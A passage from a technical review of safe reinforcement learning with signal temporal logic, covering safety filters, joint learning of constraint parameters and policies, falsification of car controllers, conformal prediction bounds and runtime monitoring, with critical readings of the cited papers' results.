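- The robot can move in any direction immediately, up to its top speed. A car that has to turn first doesn't qualify.
- The filter knows the top speeds of the robot and the targets, a bound on the disturbance, and the current positions and velocities of the targets.
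- Every rollout starts from a state in which the robot can still meet all deadlines in the worst case.

The formula may combine "always", "eventually" and "until" with finite time bounds, and an "always" or "eventually" may contain one more "always" or "eventually". The speed rule "always eventually[0,2] (speed ≤ 4)" fits if its "always" is also given a finite time bound. The hazard-response template doesn't fit, because its response applies only after a hazard. Within these limits, the method offers more safety than the word "reinforcement" in the title suggests, because most of that safety comes from knowledge of how the robot moves rather than from learning.

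Yüksel and colleagues tested the filter in simulation with two formulas and rollouts of 300 steps. The first formula required the robot to visit one of two moving charging stations in every window of 90 steps, and the robot satisfied it in 99.56 percent of cases during training. The second also required the robot to reach two randomly moving targets within set periods and stay at each for 10 steps, and the robot satisfied it in 95.2 percent of cases. Both robots earned less task reward than one without a filter, and the second earned less than the first, because the visits took time away from the task.

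#### When no permitted action exists

When the robot cannot move fast enough to satisfy the barrier condition, the filter relaxes the condition by the smallest amount ε that makes a correction possible, so it always returns an action. Yüksel and colleagues prove that the resulting delay is at most ε/c steps, where c sets how quickly b may shrink. Most violations in the tests were such short delays.

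An engineer cannot use this bound to derive the longest delay in advance, because the filter calculates ε during the run and the theorem doesn't limit how large ε can become. The proof also seems to leave out the disturbance. The barrier condition uses the robot's intended motion, while its real motion includes whatever pushes it off course. A strong push could therefore reduce the spare time by more than the theorem allows, which may explain some of the violations. Whether a short delay is harmless also depends on the rule, since two steps may be fine for reaching a charger but not for braking for a pedestrian.

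Liu and colleagues instead stop the system and end the trial if an error in the filter's learned model leads the system out of the safe region. Stopping is reasonable for a wheeled robot, but a drone can't switch off in mid-air, and a stopped robot misses every later deadline.

#### The filter has to stay

A policy trained behind a filter may be unsafe without it. In the method of Yüksel and colleagues, the task reward doesn't include charging, so it doesn't train the policy to visit the station. The policy's input is also only its current state, not the time left, so it can't predict when the filter will intervene. Compliance with the rule depends on both the policy and the filter, so both must run on the finished system. A policy trained with a reward or a cost doesn't need a filter to run, but without one, nothing corrects its mistakes.

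The filter enforces the formula even when its parameters are wrong. If the battery lasts 80 steps but the estimated deadline is 90, the filter lets the robot work until it has just enough time to arrive by step 90, and the battery may run out on the way. The satisfaction rate won't show this error, because it is measured against the estimated deadline. If the estimate is too short, the filter interrupts the robot more often than necessary, and fewer starting states leave enough time for all visits.

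A margin on the deadline protects against the first error. Wang and colleagues build a tolerance for delays into training, which provides such a margin. If the deadline is counted from the start of the rollout, a policy that arrives δ steps early still complies when the estimate was up to δ steps too long. A filter can achieve the same by subtracting δ from the time left. In the battery example, δ would have to be at least 10.

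## Learning the constraint's parameters and the policy together

All the training methods so far start from a finished formula. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the parameters of a template while they train the policy. An expert labels the policy's rollouts as safe or unsafe, the labels improve the estimate, and the new estimate changes the policy. An engineer who works this way needs only a few labelled traces at the start. (The journal version, also from 2024, has the title *Concurrent Learning of Control Policy and Unknown Safety Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. The figures below come from the preprint's version of March 2024.)

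### The loop

The inputs are a template, ten safe traces and ten unsafe ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Bayesian optimisation looks for the parameter values with the lowest misclassification rate on all the labelled traces so far.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy under the resulting formula. Each step in a state that violates the formula costs 1, and the limit on the total cost is 0. The algorithm is TD3-Lagrangian, which uses a Lagrange multiplier as in the previous section.
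3. The expert labels 50 rollouts of the policy. A rollout is unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.
4. If at least 90 percent of the rollouts are safe, the loop stops. Otherwise, the new traces join the dataset and the next round begins.

Yifru and Baheri tested the loop on three simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In Circle, a robot earns reward by driving fast near the edge of a circle, but must stay between two boundaries that cut through it. In Goal, a robot drives to a series of targets and must avoid eight round hazards. In Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner must stay below a speed limit. For Goal, they lowered the stopping threshold to 75 percent because that task has many parameters.

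| Task | Unknown parameters | Average number of rounds | Labelled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 boundary positions | 9 | 20 + 9 × 50 = 470 |
| Goal | 16 coordinates of hazard centres | 17 | 20 + 17 × 50 = 870 |
| Half Cheetah | 1 speed limit | 6 | 20 + 6 × 50 = 320 |

The last 50 labels in each case only test the final policy, because the loop ends without another fit. If every round runs the full training, as in the published algorithm, the three tasks take about 9, 25.5 and 6 million simulated steps.

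Fifty rollouts are a small sample for a stopping rule, especially when the check happens every round. A policy that is safe 80 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of producing 45 or more safe rollouts out of 50. If nine policies in a row were each safe only 80 percent of the time, the chance that at least one would pass is about 36 percent.

### Two nested problems

Yifru and Baheri describe the task as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. At the lower level, π*(p) is the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the formula with parameters p. The upper level chooses p to minimise

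f( φ(p), π*(p) )

where f is the misclassification rate. Evaluating a single candidate p exactly would mean training a policy under it and labelling that policy's rollouts. The algorithm instead checks all candidates against the existing labels and trains one policy per round. It therefore alternates between the two levels, and Yifru and Baheri don't prove that this leads to a solution of the nested problem.

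An exact solution could be worse if f counted only the rollouts of π*(p). A rule so strict that the robot stands still in a safe place would then score perfectly, since every rollout would be safe and the formula would accept it. The labelled traces from earlier rounds prevent this, because such a rule would reject the safe traces among them.

### Results against two baselines

The table compares the method with training that ignores the constraint and with training under the true constraint. The cost is the number of violating steps per episode. Episodes have 500 steps in Circle and 1,000 in the other tasks, and each number is an average over three training runs.

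| Task | No constraint: reward | Cost | True constraint: reward | Cost | Learned constraint: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 111.3 | 390.3 | 54.9 | 1.41 | 57.0 | 8.39 |
| Goal | 28.2 | 48.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Half Cheetah | 10,371 | 957.6 | 2,676 | 1.67 | 2,115 | 0.62 |

Training with the learned constraint reduces the cost by 98 percent in Circle, 50 percent in Goal and more than 99.9 percent in Half Cheetah, compared with unconstrained training. The cost is still six times as high as with the true constraint in Circle and five times as high in Goal, so Yifru and Baheri's conclusion that their method "closely mirrors" training with the true constraint holds for Half Cheetah at most. None of the costs in their table is zero, although they write that the method reached zero violations per episode in two of the three tasks.

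It is also unclear whether the costs in the last column count violations of the true constraint or of the learned one. In Circle, the true boundaries are at −1.20 and 1.0, and the learned ones are at −0.93 and 1.064, so a robot at −1.1 violates only the learned constraint and one at 1.03 violates only the true one. The cost of 8.39 could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

The stopping rule gives firmer evidence because the labels in these tests came from the true constraint. At least 90 percent of the last 50 rollouts in Circle and Half Cheetah, and at least 75 percent in Goal, contained no true violation. If the costs count true violations and these rollouts are typical, all the violating steps come from a small share of rollouts. Those unsafe rollouts would average at least 84 violating steps in Circle and 97 in Goal, far more than a brief violation would produce.

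### How close the learned limits are

| Parameter | True value | Learned value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, left boundary | −1.20 | −0.93 | too strict by 0.27 |
| Circle, right boundary | 1.0 | 1.064 | too loose by 0.064 |
| Half Cheetah, speed limit | 3.21 | 3.35 | too loose by 0.14 |
| Goal, eight hazard centres | – | – | off by 0.03 to 0.60, on average 0.25 |

The misclassification rates look better than these errors, at 2.5 percent for Circle, 5.3 percent for Goal and zero for Half Cheetah. Half Cheetah's learned speed limit is more than 4 percent too high but still classifies every test trace correctly, so it is another unidentifiable threshold.

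The loose speed limit seems to have done no harm in these runs. Almost all the final rollouts stayed within the true limit, although the formula allowed them to exceed it. The reward, which depends mainly on forward speed, was also lower than with the true constraint, so the policy apparently didn't use the extra speed it was allowed. A better algorithm could use the same formula to train a policy that runs at 3.3 throughout, and every rollout would then satisfy the learned constraint but violate the true one. An engineer should therefore be careful about reusing the formula without the policy learned alongside it.

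In Goal, the template sets the hazard radius to 0.4. The learned centre of one hazard is 0.60 away from the true centre, so the learned circles cover less than a fifth of that hazard. The misclassification rate hardly reflects this gap. An unsafe label shows that the robot entered some hazard, but not which one, so a trace counts as correctly classified even if the formula rejects it because of a different hazard. The higher reward in Goal, 16.5 against 11.5 with the true constraint, is consistent with a policy that takes short cuts through areas the formula fails to exclude.

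The published list gives the learned centres in the same order as the true ones, even though swapping two hazards doesn't change the formula. All 8! = 40,320 orderings of the eight centres are equally good. Either Yifru and Baheri matched them up afterwards, or they gave each hazard its own search range. In the second case, the search would have begun with the hazards' approximate locations.

For the other two tasks, Bayesian optimisation isn't really necessary. A trace satisfies the Circle formula if its lowest and highest positions lie between the boundaries. With 470 traces, a program could check every pair of observed extremes, about 220,000 combinations, and list all the boundaries with the lowest error. Unlike a single best value, the list would show the range of boundaries that fit the labels equally well.

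### The policy decides which traces get labels

When the constraint's parameters and the policy are learned together, the current parameter estimate shapes the policy, which produces the next traces. The traces therefore depend on the estimate, unlike in ordinary parameter estimation. This feedback corrects estimates that are too loose much better than ones that are too strict.

Suppose the true speed limit is 4, and the initial traces show only that 2 is safe and 7 is unsafe. The policy gets more reward for going faster, so it drives just below the current estimate of the limit.

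| Round | Estimated limit | Top speed of the rollouts | Label | Limits that still fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | just under 6 | unsafe | 2 to 6 |
| 2 | 5 | just under 5 | unsafe | 2 to 5 |
| 3 | 3 | just under 3 | safe | 3 to 5 |

The loop stops after round 3 because all the rollouts are safe, so the estimate stays at 3 and no later trace will show that 3.5 is safe too. The left boundary in Circle may be too strict for the same reason. A policy that never goes beyond −0.93 produces no evidence about the permitted strip between −1.20 and −0.93.

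A loose parameter estimate usually leads to unsafe rollouts, which then correct it. The error can persist if the policy doesn't use the extra freedom, as in Half Cheetah, or rarely visits the area in question, as may have happened with the misplaced hazard. Both errors could matter if the task changes, for example if a new target lies behind that hazard.

An engineer could counteract the bias by also labelling traces that the policy would not produce. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, choose each trace so that two candidate formulas disagree about it, and either label then rules out at least one of them. They tested this on 36 formulas in linear temporal logic for finite traces. When the learner compared its current formula with all remaining candidates, it found every target formula, using an average of 6.2 labels beyond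 ten initial traces. When the traces had to be possible in a given environment, an average of 2.5 labels was enough.

These numbers are not directly comparable with 470 or 870, because the formulas of Roy and Huang contain no thresholds or deadlines and a program acted as the teacher. But halving the gap around a single threshold, as described earlier, follows the same principle. Eight such labels would narrow a range of 10 to about 0.04, less than a third of the error in the Half Cheetah limit. However, it is difficult to produce a trace with a chosen top speed. In the loop, each label would require training a new policy, so this approach would save labelling effort but not computation.

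### What the experiments leave out

In the 2024 study, a program labelled each rollout without error by evaluating the true formula on it. A human labeller would have to notice whether the cheetah exceeded 3.21 at any of 1,000 steps, and telling 3.2 from 3.35 by eye seems impossible. The templates also had exactly the form of the true constraints, so the tests don't show what happens when the expert's idea of safety doesn't fit the template.

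The loop did not learn any timing parameters either. Yifru and Baheri use only temporal operators without time bounds, and all three templates have the form "always not in an unsafe state". Each constraint therefore just forbids a set of states, which an engineer could state without temporal logic. The first section showed that such constraints are too weak to express a rule like "return below 4 within two steps".

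This restriction also means the policy needs no memory. If the deadline were unknown, the policy would need a timer, and each new estimate of the deadline could make the previous round's policy a poor starting point. The labels would also be less informative, because an unsafe label doesn't show which excursion lasted too long.

Yifru and Baheri acknowledge that their method needs a template, initial data and a lot of labelling, and that it doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Its policies also violate the unknown constraint many times before the method learns it, because every round except the last produces more unsafe rollouts than the threshold allows, on top of any violations during training. For a physical robot, both the training and the rollouts would have to take place in a simulator.

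### The 2023 version: grid worlds and theorems

In an earlier paper, *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the same two researchers searched for the template as well as its parameters. An agent had to reach a certain cell of a grid within a time limit, but was given neither the cell nor the limit.

A genetic algorithm in the style of Nenzi and colleagues' ROGE searched for formulas. Q-learning then trained a policy whose only reward was the robustness of the whole episode, plus 100 if the episode satisfied the formula. The process started with 1,000 labelled random traces, 50 times as many as in the 2024 paper.

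| Grid | Unsafe rollouts in the first round | Unsafe rollouts in the last round | Misclassification rate of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 73.2% | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| 8 × 8 | 86.7% | 4.3% | 0.04 |
| 10 × 10 | 91.4% | 11.1% | 0.06 |

The repeated labelling clearly helped, but the paper doesn't include any of the learned formulas, so readers can't compare a learned time limit with the true one. The labels again came from a program. "Safe" also meant that the agent reached its goal, so the task and the constraint never conflicted, unlike in the 2024 tests.

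The paper's theorems about convergence and error rest on very strong assumptions. The convergence argument is that Q-learning finds the optimal policy if the genetic algorithm finds the optimal formula, and vice versa. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that either algorithm ever finds its optimum.

The proof for the genetic algorithm assumes suitable selection, enough exploration and well-defined mutations, then states that the search converges. It also replaces the experiments' fitness function with the policy's reward divided by the highest possible reward, and assumes that the true formula achieves this maximum. But the reward is robustness, and the earlier example of a car entering a turn showed that the loosest limit, rather than the true one, gives the highest robustness.

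The proof for Q-learning uses the standard convergence theorem, which requires the algorithm to try every action in every state infinitely often, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The theorem also requires the Markov property. A reward based on the robustness of a whole episode violates this property unless the state contains enough history.

The error bound has the form

error ≤ C₁G + C₂(1 − Q) + C₃e^(−H)

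where G measures how coarse the state description is, Q the quality of the formula and H the amount of human feedback. Yifru and Baheri posit the three terms rather than derive them, and the constants have no values. The bound therefore can't tell an engineer how many traces to label. The 2024 paper contains no such theorems.

### Learning a formula from demonstrations and rollouts

Some methods avoid labelling by treating the policy's own rollouts as bad examples. In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) start from expert demonstrations. In each round, they fit an STL formula that accepts the demonstrations and rejects the policy's rollouts, then train the policy to satisfy it. They stop when no formula can separate the two groups without error. Their method learns the formula's form, thresholds and time windows, but needs a model of how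 the robot moves.

In one test, the 300 demonstrations show a robot that goes to region A or B, then to region C, and always avoids an obstacle. With d for the distance to the centre of a region, the method learned

( eventually[2,14] (d_A < 1.5) ∨ eventually[4,12] (d_B < 0.86) ) ∧ eventually[12,20] (d_C < 0.69)

The formula leaves out the obstacle because its other clauses were enough to separate the demonstrations from the rollouts, and the method favours short formulas. This removes the only safety rule, although leaving out a redundant clause makes sense for a classifier. The time windows also count from the start of the recording, so they don't set deadlines for responding to an event.

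In a second test, a car has to stop when the car in the next lane stops for a pedestrian. The first trained policy drove so fast that it stopped far ahead of the other car, a mistake absent from the original data. Its rollouts were fed back as negative examples, and the final formula includes a speed limit of 5.55 for part of the drive. Because the formula is readable, Liu and colleagues could also add a general speed limit by hand, lower it from 10 to 4 for roadworks, and retrain the policy to obey it.

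*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) keeps the task reward separate from the constraint. Its method is a game between two programs. One searches for a formula that accepts every demonstration and rejects as many rollouts of earlier policies as possible. The other trains a policy to earn the highest reward while satisfying that formula. If a policy earns more than the expert, it is probably breaking a rule that the expert obeys. But the search favours rejecting all earlier rollouts, including harmless ones, so the formula may also forbid behaviour that merely differs from the expert's.

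Like PSTL, the language has adjustable thresholds and can state the order of events, but it has no numerical deadlines. Cho and colleagues turn each formula into an automaton and add the automaton's state to the policy's input, which gives the policy the memory it needs.

In one navigation task, the agent must always avoid red areas, and avoid blue areas until it has reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, ILCL learned distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081 for true values of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. The policies did less well than the formulas. When a robot had to insert a peg into holes at new angles, 63.3 percent of rollouts violated the true constraint. Cho and colleagues also examined only rollouts that satisfied an example formula for this task, and 11.2 percent of those violated the true constraint. This suggests most violations came from policies that did not satisfy their own formula.

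None of this work seems to include an unknown response deadline, such as the s in "slow down within s seconds of seeing a person". Gradient methods such as that of Kapoor and colleagues can fit time windows to recorded signals, but they don't update a policy along with the estimate.

### Constraints without a logic

Other researchers train a neural network to recognise unsafe behaviour instead of using a template. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) ask an evaluator to label a segment of a rollout unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state, and safe otherwise. During training, each state in a segment receives the segment's label, and the network learns which states occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

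For example, a harmless corridor next to a hazard might occur 30 times in safe segments and 40 times in unsafe ones. Its estimated probability of being safe is 30/70 = 0.43, so the method treats it as unsafe. An unsafe state never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment, so with an exact estimate the method can err only by treating safe states as unsafe. This holds only for states that appear in the labelled data.

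New policies reach new states, so Chirra and colleagues request labels only for rollouts with enough unfamiliar states. The number of requests falls as training goes on. Yifru and Baheri label a fixed 50 rollouts per round, even if they add little. Shorter segments help to locate a violation but require more labels. The learned cost depends only on the current state and action, so it can't represent a deadline unless the state includes a timer.

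*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the network a memory. The network multiplies together one factor between 0 and 1 for each step, and the product estimates the probability that the rollout has not yet violated the constraint. For the speeds 3, 5, 5, 5 and the rule "at most two samples in a row above 4", suitable factors would be 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.05. The product drops from 0.94 to about 0.05 at the third sample of 5, although the speed has not changed. Such a network could learn a deadline that nobody has specified.

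The method assumes that a violation can't be undone, which is true of any "always" rule, with or without deadlines. It needs only a safe or unsafe label for a rollout or its first part, and it collects labels where the network's uncertainty is highest. Low and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks and ran a small study with human feedback.

Without a formula, an engineer can't read off the deadline, compare it with the braking distance or shorten it by a second. Low and colleagues describe the learned factors as useful signals for control, not as a reconstruction of the true costs. PSTL makes the deadline easy to change, but someone has to know the form of the rule.

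Cho and colleagues compared ILCL with three methods that learn constraints without a logic. In new environments, the policies from all three violated the true constraint in more than 85.9 percent of rollouts. But these methods evaluate one state and action at a time, and the tasks depend on the order of events, so the result mainly shows that memory helps. A comparison with a network like Low and colleagues' would show how much the logic itself contributes.

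Some recent work still learns constraints without a logic, for example *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026). The title of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) already shows one complication. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. For a car heading towards a wall, it includes every position from which the brakes can't stop the car in time. This set depends on the brakes as well as the wall, so a constraint learned from one car may be too loose for a car with weaker brakes.

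## Testing a trained policy and measuring what constraint it meets

A trained policy may violate the formula that guided its training, or it may satisfy a much stricter one. To find out which, an engineer can use a template, which leaves the formula's numbers open, and search for the strictest values the policy satisfies. Suppose a robot must slow down within nine steps of seeing a person. If the measured deadline is six steps, the policy has three to spare, and if it is 12, the policy misses the requirement by three.

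A tight deadline fitted to ordinary rollouts may be too short, because those rollouts can miss the slowest reaction. Jin and colleagues therefore combine fitting with falsification, a search for an input that makes a system violate a formula.

### The counterexample loop

The loop starts from a template, a simulator and at least one trace:

1. Fit tight parameter values to all the traces so far, using the binary search described earlier.
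2. Search for an input whose simulated trace violates the resulting formula.
3. If the search finds one, add the trace to the others and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop and return the formula.

In an example from slides by Jin and colleagues, the first fit gives a settling time of 5 ms and an overshoot of 5 kPa. Counterexamples raise these to 5.3 ms and 5.1 kPa, and the loop ends at 6.3 ms and 5.6 kPa.

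Step 2 searches for the input with the lowest robustness. To keep the search manageable, the engineer describes each input by a few numbers, such as the size and time of a sudden change in the throttle. The software then picks a set of random starting points, lowers the robustness from each one by local search, and keeps the lowest result.

### What the loop found in car controllers

One test used a model of an automatic transmission and a template that limits car and engine speed. The loop returned 155.5 mph and 4,857 rpm, which are correct because both speeds peak when the driver holds the throttle fully open. The loop needed 120 simulations when a single number described the throttle, and 2,362 to reach the same answer with four numbers and ten starting points.

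The most useful result came from an industrial prototype, a controller for the air intake of a diesel engine. Its model had more than 4,000 blocks in Simulink, a graphical modelling program. For the overshoot of the intake pressure, the search refuted seven candidate limits and failed to refute the eighth, after 7,000 simulations in 13 hours. Jin and colleagues then measured the settling time. After four rounds it had risen almost to the end of the simulation, and the pressure still strayed outside the tolerance around its target, so it was oscillating and never settled. The designers confirmed that the oscillation was a real fault, caused by a wrong value in a lookup table. In a revised model with about 3,000 blocks, 18 rounds of the same measurement over nine hours found no such oscillation.

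The settling template did not need the oscillation's amplitude, frequency or starting time, which a formula testing directly for this fault would have had to specify. For a learned policy, a measured deadline that grows to the length of the rollout would be a similar warning, because it means that in some situation the policy never returns to the permitted range.

Measured values can also be checked against each other. In the fuel controller study, the largest deviation from the target was 0.00976, which, as expected, equals the larger of the undershoot (0.00976) and the overshoot (0.00878). But the root-mean-square error was 0.040, and a signal's root-mean-square error can't exceed its largest deviation. The formulas for these two values presumably covered different periods or inputs.

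### Why an unsuccessful search is not a proof

The loop stops when the search fails, which can happen even if violations exist. Jin and colleagues also measured the shortest time that the transmission stays in second gear after shifting into it. The answer depended heavily on the effort:

| Random starting points | Simulations | Shortest stay in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.137 s |
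| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.059 s |

An engineer who stopped after the first row would have reported a minimum stay 18 times as long as one the transmission produces. Even 0.059 s is only the shortest stay found so far. The search was difficult because the gear is a whole number, so most small changes to the throttle leave the robustness exactly the same and give the local search no direction to follow. Deadlines can cause a milder version of this problem, because robustness doesn't measure how late the policy reacts.

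Hoxha and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a powertrain model published by Ford. They looked for the shortest time in which the car shifts from second gear to first and back. About 300 tests gave 0.43 s, and a run with 1,000 tests gave 0.1 s.

As the first section noted, no algorithm can settle the question in general. The search also covers only inputs that its few numbers can describe. If it always holds the throttle constant, for example, it never tests what happens when a driver pumps the pedal. Some violations may also occur on the road but not in the simulator. Manganaris and colleagues therefore list falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification.

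Jin and colleagues argue that a formula is probably close to the truth if an extensive search finds no violation of it. This held for the speed limits but not for the time spent in second gear, at least with five starting points. Because the fitted values are tight, however, tightening any parameter by more than the tolerance is certain to make at least one recorded trace violate the formula.

### Several parameters at once

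Hoxha and colleagues search over inputs and parameters at the same time for the loosest version of the rule that some simulated trace still violates. If the parameters have a fixed polarity, the same trace also violates every stricter version. To map the trade-off between parameters, the method either changes their weights from run to run or restarts the search from the corners of the region it has already ruled out.

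They also tested the earlier rule that the car with the automatic transmission cannot reach 100 mph within a certain time and engine speed. Different weights gave 12.2 s at 6,000 rpm, 15.7 s at 4,820 rpm and 44.6 s at 3,598 rpm. Each pair proves that the simulated car can reach 100 mph within that time and engine speed. The third pair is far from the boundary between limits the car can meet and limits it cannot. In another test, apparently on the same model, the car reached 100 mph in 21 s without exceeding 3,580 rpm.

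The results are harder to interpret when a template joins separate limits with "and". For limits on vehicle and engine speed in a detailed engine model, the method returned 137.1 mph and 4,870 rpm after 1,000 simulations. A trace violates this rule if it exceeds either number, so the result doesn't show that the car can go faster than 137.1 mph. Jin and colleagues' loop needed 2,386 simulations on the same model and returned 149.8 mph and 4,883 rpm. If that fit was tight, some simulated drive came close to 149.8 mph. Measuring such limits one at a time seems clearer.

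### Neural-network controllers

Falsification needs only a simulator, so it works the same way when the controller is a neural network, though the search varies different inputs. In the transmission study, the search varies the pedal inputs. If a policy operates the pedals, the search instead varies the starting state, the slope of the road, the sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers.

FalsifyAI tests such controllers. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes it as the first tool to combine falsification with coverage, a measure of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. An outer loop uses coverage to choose which inputs to explore, and an inner loop changes those inputs slightly to lower the robustness. The outer loop might help when the robustness is flat, as with the gears, because coverage can still differ between inputs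 with equal robustness.

Other recent work tries to make the search more efficient. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) fits a decision tree to simulated trajectories and uses it to guide the search. The decision-tree version works for general STL formulas, while the paper's neural-network version handles only rules about reaching a set of states. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses language models for the search, and its running example is still the automatic transmission. These methods start from a formula with fixed numbers, but in principle any of them could perform step 2 of the loop.

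### What 100 clean rollouts establish

A search that runs 5,000 simulations without finding a violation doesn't show that violations are rarer than 1 in 5,000 in normal use. The search algorithm selected those inputs, and the inputs in normal use may be quite different. To estimate the probability of a violation, the engineer needs independent rollouts under the policy's operating conditions.

If a policy violates a fixed formula with probability p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.03 and n = 100, this is just under 5 percent. So after 100 rollouts without a violation, the engineer can rule out violation probabilities above about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This limit is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers tests with some violations. One violation in 100 rollouts raises the limit to about 4.7 percent.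 Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 rollouts without a violation.

We can also use the same n rollouts to measure a parameter. If a template has one parameter of positive polarity, such as a deadline, each rollout has a smallest deadline that it satisfies, and the measured deadline is the largest of these n values. The earlier argument about the highest speed in 99 rollouts applies as long as the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The next rollout then meets the measured deadline with probability at least n/(n + 1), or about 99 percent for n = 100.

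This figure is lower than the 3 percent bound because it is an average over all the sets of 100 rollouts that the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky set contains only mild cases and gives a deadline that is too short. The 3 percent bound means that in at least 95 percent of sets, the deadline covers at least 97 percent of future rollouts. If the engineer measures two limits from the same rollouts, the average chance that the next rollout breaks at least one of them can double to 2/(n + 1).

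### Conformal prediction

One of the earlier remedies for outliers was to disregard a few extreme traces. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does this and still gives a guarantee. The engineer chooses an acceptable failure probability δ, sorts the n values from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

(n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 96th smallest value, which leaves out the four largest. The next rollout's value is at or below this bound with probability at least 95 percent. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the method works for any policy and any distribution of rollouts. The method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ rollouts, which is 19 for 95 percent coverage and 999 for 99.9 percent.

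The method also gives a robustness margin that the next rollout will probably meet or exceed. One example is a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. For 228 steps, the pole's angle must stay within 0.2 of upright and the cart within 4.5 of the centre. With 100 rollouts and δ = 0.05, the margin averaged 0.113 over 500 repetitions of the test.

A margin of 0.113 means that, with a probability of at least 95 percent, the policy keeps the angle within 0.2 − 0.113 = 0.087, less than half the required limit. The same margin lowers the cart's position limit only from 4.5 to 4.387, so the result gives little information about the cart's movement. The cart may hardly move, and a template with a separate parameter for its position would show this.

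### What breaks the guarantee

These guarantees require the next rollout to come from the same distribution as the test rollouts. If the engineer tested the policy on dry roads, they don't apply on ice. If the new conditions change the probability of any event by at most 2 percentage points, a deadline that covered 95 percent of rollouts still covers at least 93 percent. An engineer who needs 95 percent under the new conditions can therefore aim for 97 percent in the test. Robust conformal prediction makes this kind of correction for several measures of change, and *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies it to STL monitors. The engineer still has to know how much the conditions can change, which is often unclear when moving from a simulator to the real world. If the possible change is too large, the method can only return an infinite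 bound.

Retraining the policy also ends the guarantee, because the old rollouts came from a different policy. If the engineer retrains it on the starting states where it failed and then repeats the test with the same states, a good result may only show that the policy has learned those cases.

The more policies an engineer tests before choosing one, the more likely it is that an unsafe policy passes by luck, as with the repeated checks in Yifru and Baheri's loop. The final policy therefore needs to be tested on rollouts that were not used to train or select it.

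Even a valid guarantee averages over situations. If 2 percent of rollouts take place in rain and the policy fails in all of them, a 95 percent guarantee can still be correct. For each parameter, it is therefore worth reporting both the value that covers 95 percent of ordinary rollouts and the worst value that a targeted search found.

### Monitoring during operation

No test rules out every violation, so engineers may also want to monitor the formula while the policy is running. This is difficult because the formula refers to the future. For example, under the rule "if the speed exceeds 4, it is at most 4 within two steps", a car that has just reached a speed of 5 has neither obeyed nor broken the rule yet. The formula horizon is two steps, and *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014) computes the robustness once the samples up to the horizon are available.

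*mstlo* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that can wait in this way or report a verdict as soon as no continuation could change it. Until then, the verdict is "unknown", as in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023). *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gives more detail by computing an interval that contains every robustness value still possible. For speeds between 0 and 8, the intervals for a car that has just reached 5 develop as follows:

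| Speeds so far | Possible robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 to 4 | unknown |
| 5, 3 | 1 to 4 | obeyed |
| 5, 3, 5 | 1 | obeyed |
| 5, 6 | −1 to 4 | unknown |
| 5, 6, 7 | −1 | broken |

In the second row, the monitor can report compliance one step early because the car has already returned below 4. These verdicts apply to a single excursion. If the rule covers the whole drive, one late return is enough to establish a violation, but the monitor can't confirm compliance until the drive ends.

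The interval is the same after "5" as after "5, 6", although the second car is faster and has only one step left. The monitor assumes that any speed from 0 to 8 could come next. For the car in the earlier filter example, which can change its speed by at most 1 per step, the violation is already certain after "5, 6". To warn in time, a monitor needs some information about how the system moves.

#### Predicting the verdict

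In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use a recurrent neural network to predict the rest of a trace, then compute the predicted trace's robustness. On separate recordings, they measure how much such predictions overestimate the true robustness. Conformal prediction uses these errors to compute a bound C that has at least a 95 percent chance of covering the next error. If the predicted robustness is greater than C, the monitor reports the trace as safe. When an engineer revises a threshold or deadline, C must be recomputed from the recordings, but the network doesn't need retraining.

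They tested this on two neural-network controllers that keep a car in its lane during a long left turn in the CARLA driving simulator. One rule limits the deviation from the centre of the lane to 2.25 after the first 10 seconds. The other is the excursion template with a hold time, where the limit is 1.25 and the return and hold times are 5 seconds each.

For each controller, 700 drives were used to train the predictor, 200 to compute C and 100 to test the monitor. Under the first rule, the error stayed within C in 95 of the 100 test drives for each controller, which matches the target. The monitor gave one false all-clear for one controller and none for the other. These counts don't show how useful the monitor was, because a monitor that never gave the all-clear would have given no false ones.

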